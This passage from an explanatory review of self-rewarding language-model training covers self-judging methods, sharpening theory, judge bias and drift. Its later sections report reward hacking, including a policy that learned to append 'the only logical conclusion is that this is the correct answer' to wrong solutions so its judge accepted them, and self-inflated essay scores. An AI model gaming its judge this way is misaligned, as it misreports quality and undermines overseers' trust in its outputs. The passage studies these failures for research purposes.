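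GRPO uses all four responses, not only A and C, so it matters that the judge overrated D. Training makes D's false answer less likely, but the push against it is much weaker than the push against C, which is correct. If D had averaged 4.00, DPO would still have paired A with C, but GRPO would have given D an advantage of +0.39 and reinforced the false claim.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If one stray mark raises a response's average to 4.33 while the other three responses each average 4.00, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, more than A gets for being clearly the best answer about the Moon.

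### A frozen copy as judge

The simplest arrangement uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Its standards cannot drift, but it cannot improve either, and training can keep pushing the policy toward answers that the judge overrates.

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement, under the name RLSR, on mathematical problems. A program could check the answers, but the reward did not use it. In the first task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. Finding such an expression takes some searching, but checking one takes a single calculation, so self-judging should have a good chance of working.

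The policy and judge both started as Qwen2.5-7B. The judge received only the problem and the final answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The team tried four judging prompts. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with each prompt. With three of them, the policy later learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's rewards diverged from the true ones. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20% over the baseline, as much as it did when a program supplied the rewards.

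All four prompts would therefore have passed a check of the judge made only at the start of training. The team could identify the good one because Countdown has an automatic checker. Self-judging would be most useful for tasks without a checker, where this comparison isn't possible.

On a set of simple integration problems, the judge accepted roughly 10% of wrong answers and rejected roughly 10% of correct ones, yet the policy still improved. This improvement supports the idea that training can tolerate a moderate number of judging errors. Wrong acceptances slowly became more common during training, although some of the answers involved were correct but in a format that the checking program could not read. The slow rise would also be expected if the policy was beginning to exploit the judge.

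In the most self-contained experiment, Qwen2.5-7B also wrote its own practice problems by varying questions from the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam. It then scored 43% on that exam, which the team reports as an 8% improvement, compared with GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has 20 problems, so the one-point lead equals a fifth of a problem. Because the model practised on variants of the exam questions, it is also harder to know how well the gain would carry over to other integrals.

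The score then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge limited it, but they did not test a judge that learned. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 67%. GPT-4o itself scored only 42% on the exam, so a judge need not be the better solver. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong solutions misled GPT-4 when it graded mathematics. A judge can check an integral by differentiating it, and hiding the working removes much of the text that could mislead the judge.

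### A small model judging itself

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, used a frozen copy of the policy to judge responses to medical and scientific questions with no single right answer. Each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion True or False, and the policy earns the weight of every criterion its response meets.

The method then divides the reward $r$ for each criterion among the response's tokens, according to how much they influenced the verdict:

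$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}\; r$$

The vector $e_t$ represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that vector. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the reward concentrates on the most influential tokens. If a response earns a point for advising someone to call an ambulance, the tokens containing that advice should get most of the reward. Computing the shares for a verdict takes one backward pass through the judge.

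The team tested self-judging by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four judges. The questions were medical (HealthBench and RaR-Medicine) and academic (ResearchQA and RaR-Science). Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct graded the trained policies' answers against each question's criteria.

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
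| Frozen copy of the policy, 1.5B | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Self-judging achieved over 90% of the average gain from using the 30-billion-parameter judge. That judge may have had an advantage, since it appears to be the same model as the final grader.

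The most likely reason judge size mattered so little is that the criteria already told the judge what to check. Checking whether a response mentions a particular symptom is much easier than deciding which symptoms it should mention. In EvoLM, too, a small judge performed far better when its rubric contained the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a small model can apply outside criteria to its own responses, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could judge them without such help. The final grader also used criteria from the same datasets, and no people compared the responses.

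The token-level rewards accounted for less than half of the improvement. Ordinary GRPO, with one reward per response, averaged 41.7, so dividing the reward among tokens added about 3 points. One comparison in the *Grad2Reward* paper lists the untrained model's scores as those of ordinary GRPO, which makes the benefit look much larger.

### A judge that learns with the policy

In Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning (*SERL*), Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train the policy and judge together as one model. The method, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses only prompts from existing datasets, with no reference answers or preference labels.

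For each prompt, the model writes four responses, which form six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgements. A response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

Suppose there is one judgement per pair, and A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B each win two of their three comparisons, while C and D each win one, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The judgements contain a cycle, because A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, but the win rates still give a usable ranking.

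The judge's reward depends on whether each judgement $J$ agrees with that ranking:

$$R_J = \mathrm{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

Here $R_A$ is a response's reward. In the example, preferring A to C, B to C and B to D each earns +1. Preferring D to A earns −1 because D ranks lower overall. The other two judgements compare tied responses and earn 0. GRPO then trains the model on both the responses and the judgements.

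This reward trains the judge to agree with its own usual preferences, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that in the earlier coat example, the judge usually prefers the fluent answer of £80 to the clumsy answer of £75. If it works out the price in one judgement and picks £75, that judgement earns −1.

Rules on order and length limit more obvious biases. The order of the responses is swapped in half the comparisons, and a comparison counts towards a response's reward only if the two lengths are within about 20% of each other. Shorter winners also earn slightly more, so a win by a 1,100-character response over a 1,000-character one counts as 0.91. Without the length rules, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations instead of stabilising at about 600. Without the swapping, the judge began to prefer whichever response came second.

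SERL omits GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing keeps the policy or the judge close to its original behaviour. The runs were short, which may have limited the drift. The reported gain averaged 10.33 points across three kinds of task within 48 steps.

The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
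|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.37 | 55.07 |
| Full SERL | 59.90 | 69.88 |
| Without the judge's reward | 54.50 | 65.47 |
| Without the policy's reward | 51.47 | 54.95 |
| Without swapping the order | 54.01 | 63.33 |

Average length fell slightly, from 3,100 to 3,017 characters, so greater length does not explain the gain. The trained model came close to the 62.16% scored by Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size.

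Rewarding the judge accounted for 5.4 of the 7.5 points gained on the length-controlled measure, but only 4.4 of the 14.8 gained on the raw one. Ou and colleagues conclude that a better judge gave the policy better feedback. More consistent judgements could also have helped by making the rewards less noisy, even if the judge's preferences were no more accurate. Training the model only to judge did not improve its responses.

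SERL also scored higher than ordinary self-rewarding (51.29%) and Meta-Rewarding (54.73%), but the team ran both without the seed examples that normally teach the model to grade. Yuan and colleagues had already found that their loop produced far fewer preference pairs without those examples. The comparison supports SERL as a way to train without seed data, but it does not show that it beats the original methods.

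GPT-4o preferred the SERL-trained model to the original, with win rates of 62.83% on summaries and 61.50% on stories. These figures are not corrected for length, and training made summaries 12% longer and stories 21% longer. A model trained instead with an outside reward, based on how many words its summaries shared with human-written ones, wrote very short summaries, and SERL had a 99.17% win rate against it.

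### Self-judging in released models

Developers of much larger models have also adopted self-judging. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own responses during training on tasks such as research reports, where a program cannot check the result. According to the company's announcement, the model based its feedback on rubrics.

K2 compares its responses in pairs using several rubrics. Some describe the qualities the developers want in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and others are human-written rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Before reinforcement learning, the developers used public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge.

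Tasks with checkable answers provide a way to correct the judge during training. When K2 attempts a mathematics problem, a program can check which attempts are correct, and the developers keep updating the critic with those results. If the critic scores an elegant wrong solution above an awkward correct one, these updates can correct the error. Neither a frozen copy nor SERL's consistency reward provides this correction.

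The method depends on the critic becoming a better judge of other work by learning from checkable tasks. Such training could plausibly correct general faults, such as a preference for confident answers, but it is less clear how checking equations would teach a critic to recognise a good story. Yu and colleagues' judge, which was trained partly on solutions marked right or wrong, did much better than its rival on reasoning but no better on difficult chat pairs. Moonshot AI credits its approach with improvements in creative writing and complex reasoning, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a frozen critic or a separate reward model.

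DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 24 April 2026, also serves as its own reward model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers use rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy network itself replaces the usual reward model, acting as a "generative reward model" that evaluates responses using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the model in the SERL experiments.

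DeepSeek's developers guide the judge with rubrics and a "minimal set of diverse human annotations". They do not give the number of annotations or explain how they reward a judgement, so it is unclear whether the judge learns from human labels, checkable answers or its own consistency. They call its scoring highly robust, but their description includes no measurement of its accuracy and no run with a separate judge.

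The effect of self-judging on the released model is also indirect. The developers use GRPO to train specialist models in different fields, then train a single model to imitate more than ten of them on text that the single model writes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports benchmark results for the model that comes out of this whole process, and these results cannot show how much self-judging contributed.

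## Why a model might learn from its own verdicts

All these methods face an objection of principle, which is that a model cannot teach itself what it does not know. Information theory gives the objection an exact form. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a set of questions, $\theta_0$ the model's weights, and $\theta_1$ its weights after training on its own responses and verdicts. If nothing else enters the loop except random numbers, $\theta_1$ depends on $A$ only through $\theta_0$, and the data-processing inequality gives

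$$I(A;\theta_1) \le I(A;\theta_0).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This kind of training can lose information about the answers but cannot add any.

Few real loops are that closed, because human-ranked seed data, new prompts and an outside model that picks checkpoints can all bring in information. But the objection still applies to the part of the gain that self-judging is supposed to explain. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that a model needs a criterion that can prove it wrong in order to improve, and that it does not improve by reproducing its own output distribution.

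The usual reply is that the inequality holds, but mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited time could extract from the weights, not what the model writes when asked a question. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so the solution adds no information, but most people would still find it useful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can likewise hold "hidden knowledge" that is hard to reach by sampling. On this view, training makes the model reliably produce what it already produces some of the time. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point, describing the gain as computational rather than statistical.

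### A model that is right 30% of the time

Suppose a model answers the earlier coat question correctly (£75) in 30% of samples, answers £80 in 40%, and gives various other wrong answers in the remaining 30%. In best-of-$N$ selection, the model writes $N$ responses, the judge picks the one it rates highest, and training teaches the model to imitate the selected responses.

If the judge always ranks £75 first, it picks the right answer whenever at least one sample contains it, which has probability $1 - 0.7^N$. If the judge ranks £80 first and £75 second, it picks the right answer only when £75 appears and £80 does not, which has probability $0.6^N - 0.3^N$.

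| Samples per question | £75 selected, judge prefers £75 | £75 selected, judge prefers £80 | £80 selected, judge prefers £80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 27% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 12% | 87% |
| 8 | 94% | 2% | 98% |

With the first judge and eight samples, a model that imitates the selections perfectly is right 94% of the time in a single attempt. The gains compound over rounds. If the judge does not change, two rounds with four samples each have the same effect as one round with sixteen, and raise the model's accuracy to 99.7%.

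Training with the second judge makes the model give a wrong answer just as consistently. The damage is also hard to undo, because the correct answer, £75, now appears in only 2% of responses, so a better judge would rarely be able to select it.

A judge's average accuracy can hide this second case. Suppose a judge reliably prefers the right answer on 70% of questions and a wrong one on the rest. Its measured accuracy would be 70%, well above chance. Strong selection would then take the model from 30% to about 70% correct overall, while making it almost always wrong on the other 30% of questions.

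### What sharpening means

Huang and colleagues use the name sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards responses to which it gives a higher self-reward. Their theorems use a very simple self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response under the original model:

$$r_{\mathrm{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Unlike the implicit reward in DPO, this score does not subtract the log-probability under a reference model. Let $y^*(x)$ be the response with the highest score for prompt $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

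$$\Pr_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model must give the response it originally scored highest at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

A language model needs training to find its own likeliest response because it chooses one token at a time, and the likeliest first token need not begin the likeliest response. Suppose a response starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 30%. After B, there is only one continuation, so that full response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, starts with A and misses the likeliest response. In the worst case, finding that response is computationally intractable, although scoring any given one is easy.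 Once a response has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is certain to find it, so sharpening to $\delta < 1/2$ is often enough.

### The coverage condition and the guarantees

A model can select its favourite response only if that response turns up among its samples. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

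If the favourite has a probability of 30% on every prompt, the coefficient is 3.3. If its probability is one in a million on one prompt in a hundred, the coefficient exceeds 10,000, however high it is on the others. Huang and colleagues prove that for the hardest families of models, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$.

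The best-of-$N$ version comes close to that limit. It fine-tunes on the likeliest of $N$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, and the share of prompts on which it fails to sharpen is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\, n} + \frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(2/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\rho$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The first term shrinks with more prompts, and the second shrinks with more samples per prompt. More prompts therefore cannot make up for too few samples when coverage is poor. The proof also assumes that the model family includes a model that reproduces the best-of-$N$ choices.

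The reinforcement-learning version maximises the same self-reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal solution raises every probability to a power and rescales:

$$\pi_\beta^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives a sharper distribution. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a DPO-style method that uses only two responses per prompt, but it requires a margin between the two most likely responses, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that margin. Separating responses with probabilities of 30% and 29% would take about 210 times as many samples as separating 30% from 20%. Best-of-$N$ avoids this problem because it picks the more likely response once both have appeared.

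In return, reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the need for coverage. If the method earns a bonus for exploring unusual responses, the guarantee depends on how complicated the model family is instead of on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. For linear softmax models, a simple family, this can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. At least in this idealised setting, a model can therefore learn a response that it rarely writes at first.

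### When the favourite response is wrong

None of these guarantees covers correctness. If each answer to the coat question has a single wording, £80 is the most likely response, and the log-probability reward behaves exactly like the second judge in the table.

Raising response probabilities to a power can favour wrong responses even when the model is usually right, because the correct ones may be spread over more wordings. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are correct but spread over 600 wordings, each with a probability of 0.1%, while the wrong 40% has only eight wordings, each with 5%. Squaring the probabilities, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, reduces the share of correct responses from 60% to 3%. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses such cases by comparing the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. Raising the exponent slightly increases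 the share of correct responses when their average is higher, and reduces it when their average is lower, as in this example.

In practice, likelier responses tend to be better on the tasks that Huang and colleagues tested. They gave seven models six sets of questions in mathematics, science and logic, and selected the likeliest of 50 sampled responses. The selected response beat an ordinary random sample for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model gained on at least one task. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, both when the model was poor at the task and when the method favoured short responses, which have higher probabilities but leave out useful working.

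They then trained models on the selected responses for four of the more promising combinations. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of nearly 6%. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they probably overstate the gains a little.

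Coverage was also high, since 50 samples almost always included a correct answer. But several of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would usually include one too.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the analysis to rewards based on majority votes and other measures of confidence. They conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every such method, and the timing depended more on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness than on the training settings. Their analysis does not cover general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues.

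### The generation-verification gap

Whether a prompted judge knows better than the policy is something one can measure without training anything. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the change in average quality when a verifier's verdicts filter or reweight a generator's responses:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

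Here $J$ is average quality measured by an independent standard, such as the share of correct answers. The generator is $f$, the verifier $g$ gives scores $\hat u_g$, and $w$ turns those scores into weights. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

If the model that answers the coat question correctly 30% of the time accepts, as a verifier, 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, then 53% of the responses it accepts are correct, and the gap is 23 points. The relative gap is those 23 points divided by the 70 points left for improvement, or 0.33.

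Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had the same model verify each response once. The verifier either gave a probability that the response was correct, wrote out its reasoning before a score or verdict, or compared responses in a knockout tournament. They used models without instruction training so that earlier preference training would not affect the results.

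On mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap whenever the verifier reasoned before judging. Some small models, including Llama 2 7B, gained nothing with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute.

The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen2 models, the gap under the probability method shrank from 5.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4 at 72 billion. Part of the difference between the relative and absolute results is arithmetic, since a two-point gap is a relative gap of 4% for a model with 50% accuracy and 20% for one with 90%. Adjusting for accuracy is reasonable because stronger models make subtler mistakes. When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and verifier, a stronger verifier widened the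 gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. But the relative gap doesn't measure how many points a larger model will gain.

The gap nearly disappeared on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. This is probably because a model can either recall a fact or not, and has no other way to check it.

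Sudoku should be the opposite case, since checking a grid is far easier than filling one in. On 4×4 puzzles, Qwen2-72B went from 9% correct to 26% after filtering its own attempts, but the Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, apparently because they could not check the grids reliably.

### Why the gap closes

When Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters were trained on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the verifier failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training removed them.

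They also found that the first round can look better than it is. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more accuracy than filtering could explain, because fine-tuning had taught them to put answers in the format the grading program required. In a comparison of scores before and after training, this would have looked like self-improvement.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with the majority-vote method R-Zero for 15 rounds, and accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined. They also fitted a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. The difference reached zero in round 3, just before the peak. It may help in deciding when to stop training, but it measures whether the text is new rather than whether it is true, since nonsense is also hard to predict.

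### The 2026 guarantees for repeated rounds

Huang and colleagues analyse a reward that stays fixed at the original model's log-probabilities. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, let the reward change with the model, so that in round $t$ it is

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

Each round samples $n$ prompts and two responses to each, then uses a DPO-style loss to train the next model to reflect the difference in the two responses' rewards. The central quantity is again the average inverse probability of the model's most probable response, which Fu and colleagues call the policy condition number, $\kappa_t$.

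Their first theorem shows that, in the hardest cases, any algorithm run for a single round leaves some prompts on which the new model gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half. The share of such prompts is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, so a starting model that spreads its probability thinly needs a great deal of data to make it small.

The second theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

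$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest log-probability margin between the favourite and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives its favourite response on any prompt. Both must stay above zero, and the model family must contain the ideal solution of each update. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, while the term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model by first making the model consistent and then letting it learn efficiently.

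The formula supports a weaker conclusion. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so the second term of $B_T$ is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and the largest possible $\kappa_0$, $B_T$ is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, and it never falls below 10. A poor starting model still affects the bound through $c$. The paper also gives a number of rounds that is enough to remove the starting model's influence, $\log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$ up to a constant, but this number is always zero or negative because $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1.

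Long responses weaken the guarantee further. If no token in a 200-token response has a probability above 0.9, the whole response has a probability of at most about 7 in 10 billion. Unless the margin is very large, the bound is not useful until $n$ reaches the billions. The two main rounds of the original self-rewarding experiment used fewer than 11,000 pairs in total.

Most importantly, the "optimal response" $y_T^*$ is the response to which the final model assigns the highest probability. A model that answers £80 every time satisfies the theorem, whether or not £80 is correct. The theorem is about confidence, so any conclusion about quality needs a further assumption linking the two. Fu and colleagues also prove a version for linear softmax models, and say that extending their results to full-scale transformers, the networks behind modern language models, remains an open problem.

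### From log-probability to a prompted judge

Fu and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of self-rewarding language models, including Yuan and colleagues' original method. But that method rewards a response according to its rubric score, not its log-probability, and the two can rank responses in opposite orders.

Huang and colleagues note that using a prompted judge can still be described as sharpening, with the judge's score as the self-reward. They did not test this, and the positive guarantees do not carry over. Whole-number scores often tie, so there may be no single highest-scoring response and no margin between it and the rest. The proof for repeated rounds also relies on the reward being the policy's own log-probability, so that making a response more likely directly raises its reward. When a prompted judge shares weights with the policy, the same update could raise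 the response's score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A prompted judge has one advantage over log-probability, because it can reject the model's most common answer. A model that usually writes £80 may notice the mistake when asked to check the arithmetic. He et al. report preliminary evidence of this advantage. In their experiments, models trained on their own checks of their answers kept improving, while training on confidence-based rewards collapsed.

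### What follows for steps 1 and 5

Theory does not establish step 1, the claim that a model can rank its own responses better than chance. The sharpening theorems take the self-reward as given, and complexity theory explains only why checking might be easier than writing. Direct measurements support the claim for mathematics with sufficiently capable models, but offer little support for factual recall. This fits the original experiment, where factual recall got slightly worse during self-judging. The claim also has to hold for each question, because a model that ranks well on average can still consistently prefer the same wrong answer on some questions.

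For step 5, the no-new-information objection is weaker than it first appears. The data-processing inequality limits the loop to the information in the model and its inputs, which includes everything the model retained from pretraining, so the loop can still surpass the quality of a few thousand human labels. But with a fixed judge, selection can take the policy no further than the best responses, by the judge's standards, that the policy can find. Going further requires a judge that improves or information from outside, and none of these theorems shows that a judge will improve by training on its own verdicts.

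## Bias, drift and reward hacking in self-judged training

A model that ranks its own responses better than chance can still fail to learn from the rankings. The argument for self-judging also assumes that training on the rankings improves the responses and not only their scores, and that the judge's errors do not grow as the policy is optimised against them. The judge's own scores cannot test either assumption, because they rise both when the responses improve and when the policy learns to produce something the judge overrates. Testing these assumptions therefore requires a measure the judge does not influence, such as an answer key or human ratings.

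### Self-preference, judge drift and reward hacking

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by another author. For example, two models might explain equally well why the Moon always shows us the same face, yet each might pick its own explanation as better. This bias can occur without any self-judged training.

Judge drift, as in Meta-Rewarding, is a change in the judge itself. For example, the judge might score an answer 3 points before training and score the same answer 4 points afterwards.

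In reward hacking, the policy learns to earn more reward without writing better responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model that learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" to wrong solutions, which its judge then accepted.

Researchers can test for self-preference by changing the author of a response while holding its quality constant, for drift by having the judge rescore a fixed set of responses after training, and for reward hacking by comparing the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. Reward hacking can occur without drift, since Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy peak and then decline under two of the frozen judges they tried.

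Drift can also be harmless or even useful. The judge in *J-Zero* changed throughout training, and its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a judge that merely changes from one that collapses. In its terms, a judge has collapsed when it can no longer tell good responses from bad ones or has learned exploitable shortcuts.

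### Do models favour their own text?

The best-known early evidence that language models favour their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by the three models and by people. If two unbiased models judge a pair containing one summary from each, the probabilities they give to their own summaries should add up to 1. The sums were greater than 1. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, self-preference rose in proportion. They suspected that recognition causes the preference, but noted that the correlation does not prove it.

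A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using pairs with exactly one correct answer in mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check correctness. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematical answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it in 86% of cases. Both figures can hold because the model was seldom wrong on a problem that the other model got right. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the mistaken preferences.

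Even the 86% may not reflect a preference for the model's own text, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept any plausible wrong answer, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

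On AlpacaEval questions, the remaining bias was close to zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models, but it was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides evidence of a real effect on medical questions too. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and for seven of the eight judges this persisted without a scoring rubric. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, which suggests that shared habits and beliefs matter more than self-recognition.

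In the standard self-rewarding loop, a judge's general preference for its own text has no effect, because the current policy wrote both responses and any bonus for authorship cancels out. This preference could matter in methods that mix authors or versions, such as Temporal Self-Rewarding, and it may have added to the gap between the shares of revisions accepted by SPaR's refiner (90.5%) and GPT-4o (79.0%). Roytburg and colleagues separated self-preference from a judge's failure to notice mistakes. That failure does not cancel out, because the judge will also miss those mistakes in the samples it writes and ranks.

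### Inflated scores without any training

A model can inflate its own scores even when its weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both author and judge of college application essays. They started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and gave advice, and the author rewrote it. Human readers separately scored each version using the same rubric.

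GPT-3.5's scores for its essays rose well above those of human readers, whose scores fell for the last version. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the preceding discussion, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the shared conversation and not just on how GPT-3.5 scores essays. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4.

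Self-rewarding training usually has the judge score each response in a new context, so the judge and the policy don't share a conversation. They still share weights, and training adds thousands of updates towards whatever the judge accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the effect of such updates when the judge has a known bias. When the bias favoured self-praise or certain wording, the measured reward and an unbiased reward rose together until a particular training step. After that, the measured reward kept climbing while the unbiased one levelled off or fell. In two other settings the policy did not exploit the bias, possibly because it rarely wrote anything that triggered it. A short run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound.

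### An answer key the judge never saw

An audit from July 2026 measured the divergence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's final answer and a short account of the working, but not the correct solution. In each round, the policy answered 128 training questions four times each. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of answers, with one the judge had accepted as the chosen response and one it had rejected as the rejected response.

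After each round, the judge assessed the policy's answers to 1,319 held-out questions, and a program checked the same answers against a key that neither the policy nor the judge had seen. The judge passed 72% of the answers at the first measurement and 94% at the second, while the policy's accuracy against the key stayed at about 20%. The figures are averages over three runs.

A judge can accept an answer in two ways, either by correctly accepting a right one or by mistakenly accepting a wrong one. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate), and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The pass rate is then

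$$p = a \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

Before training, $a$ was 0.209, TPR was 0.964 and FPR was 0.651, so

$$p = 0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716.$$

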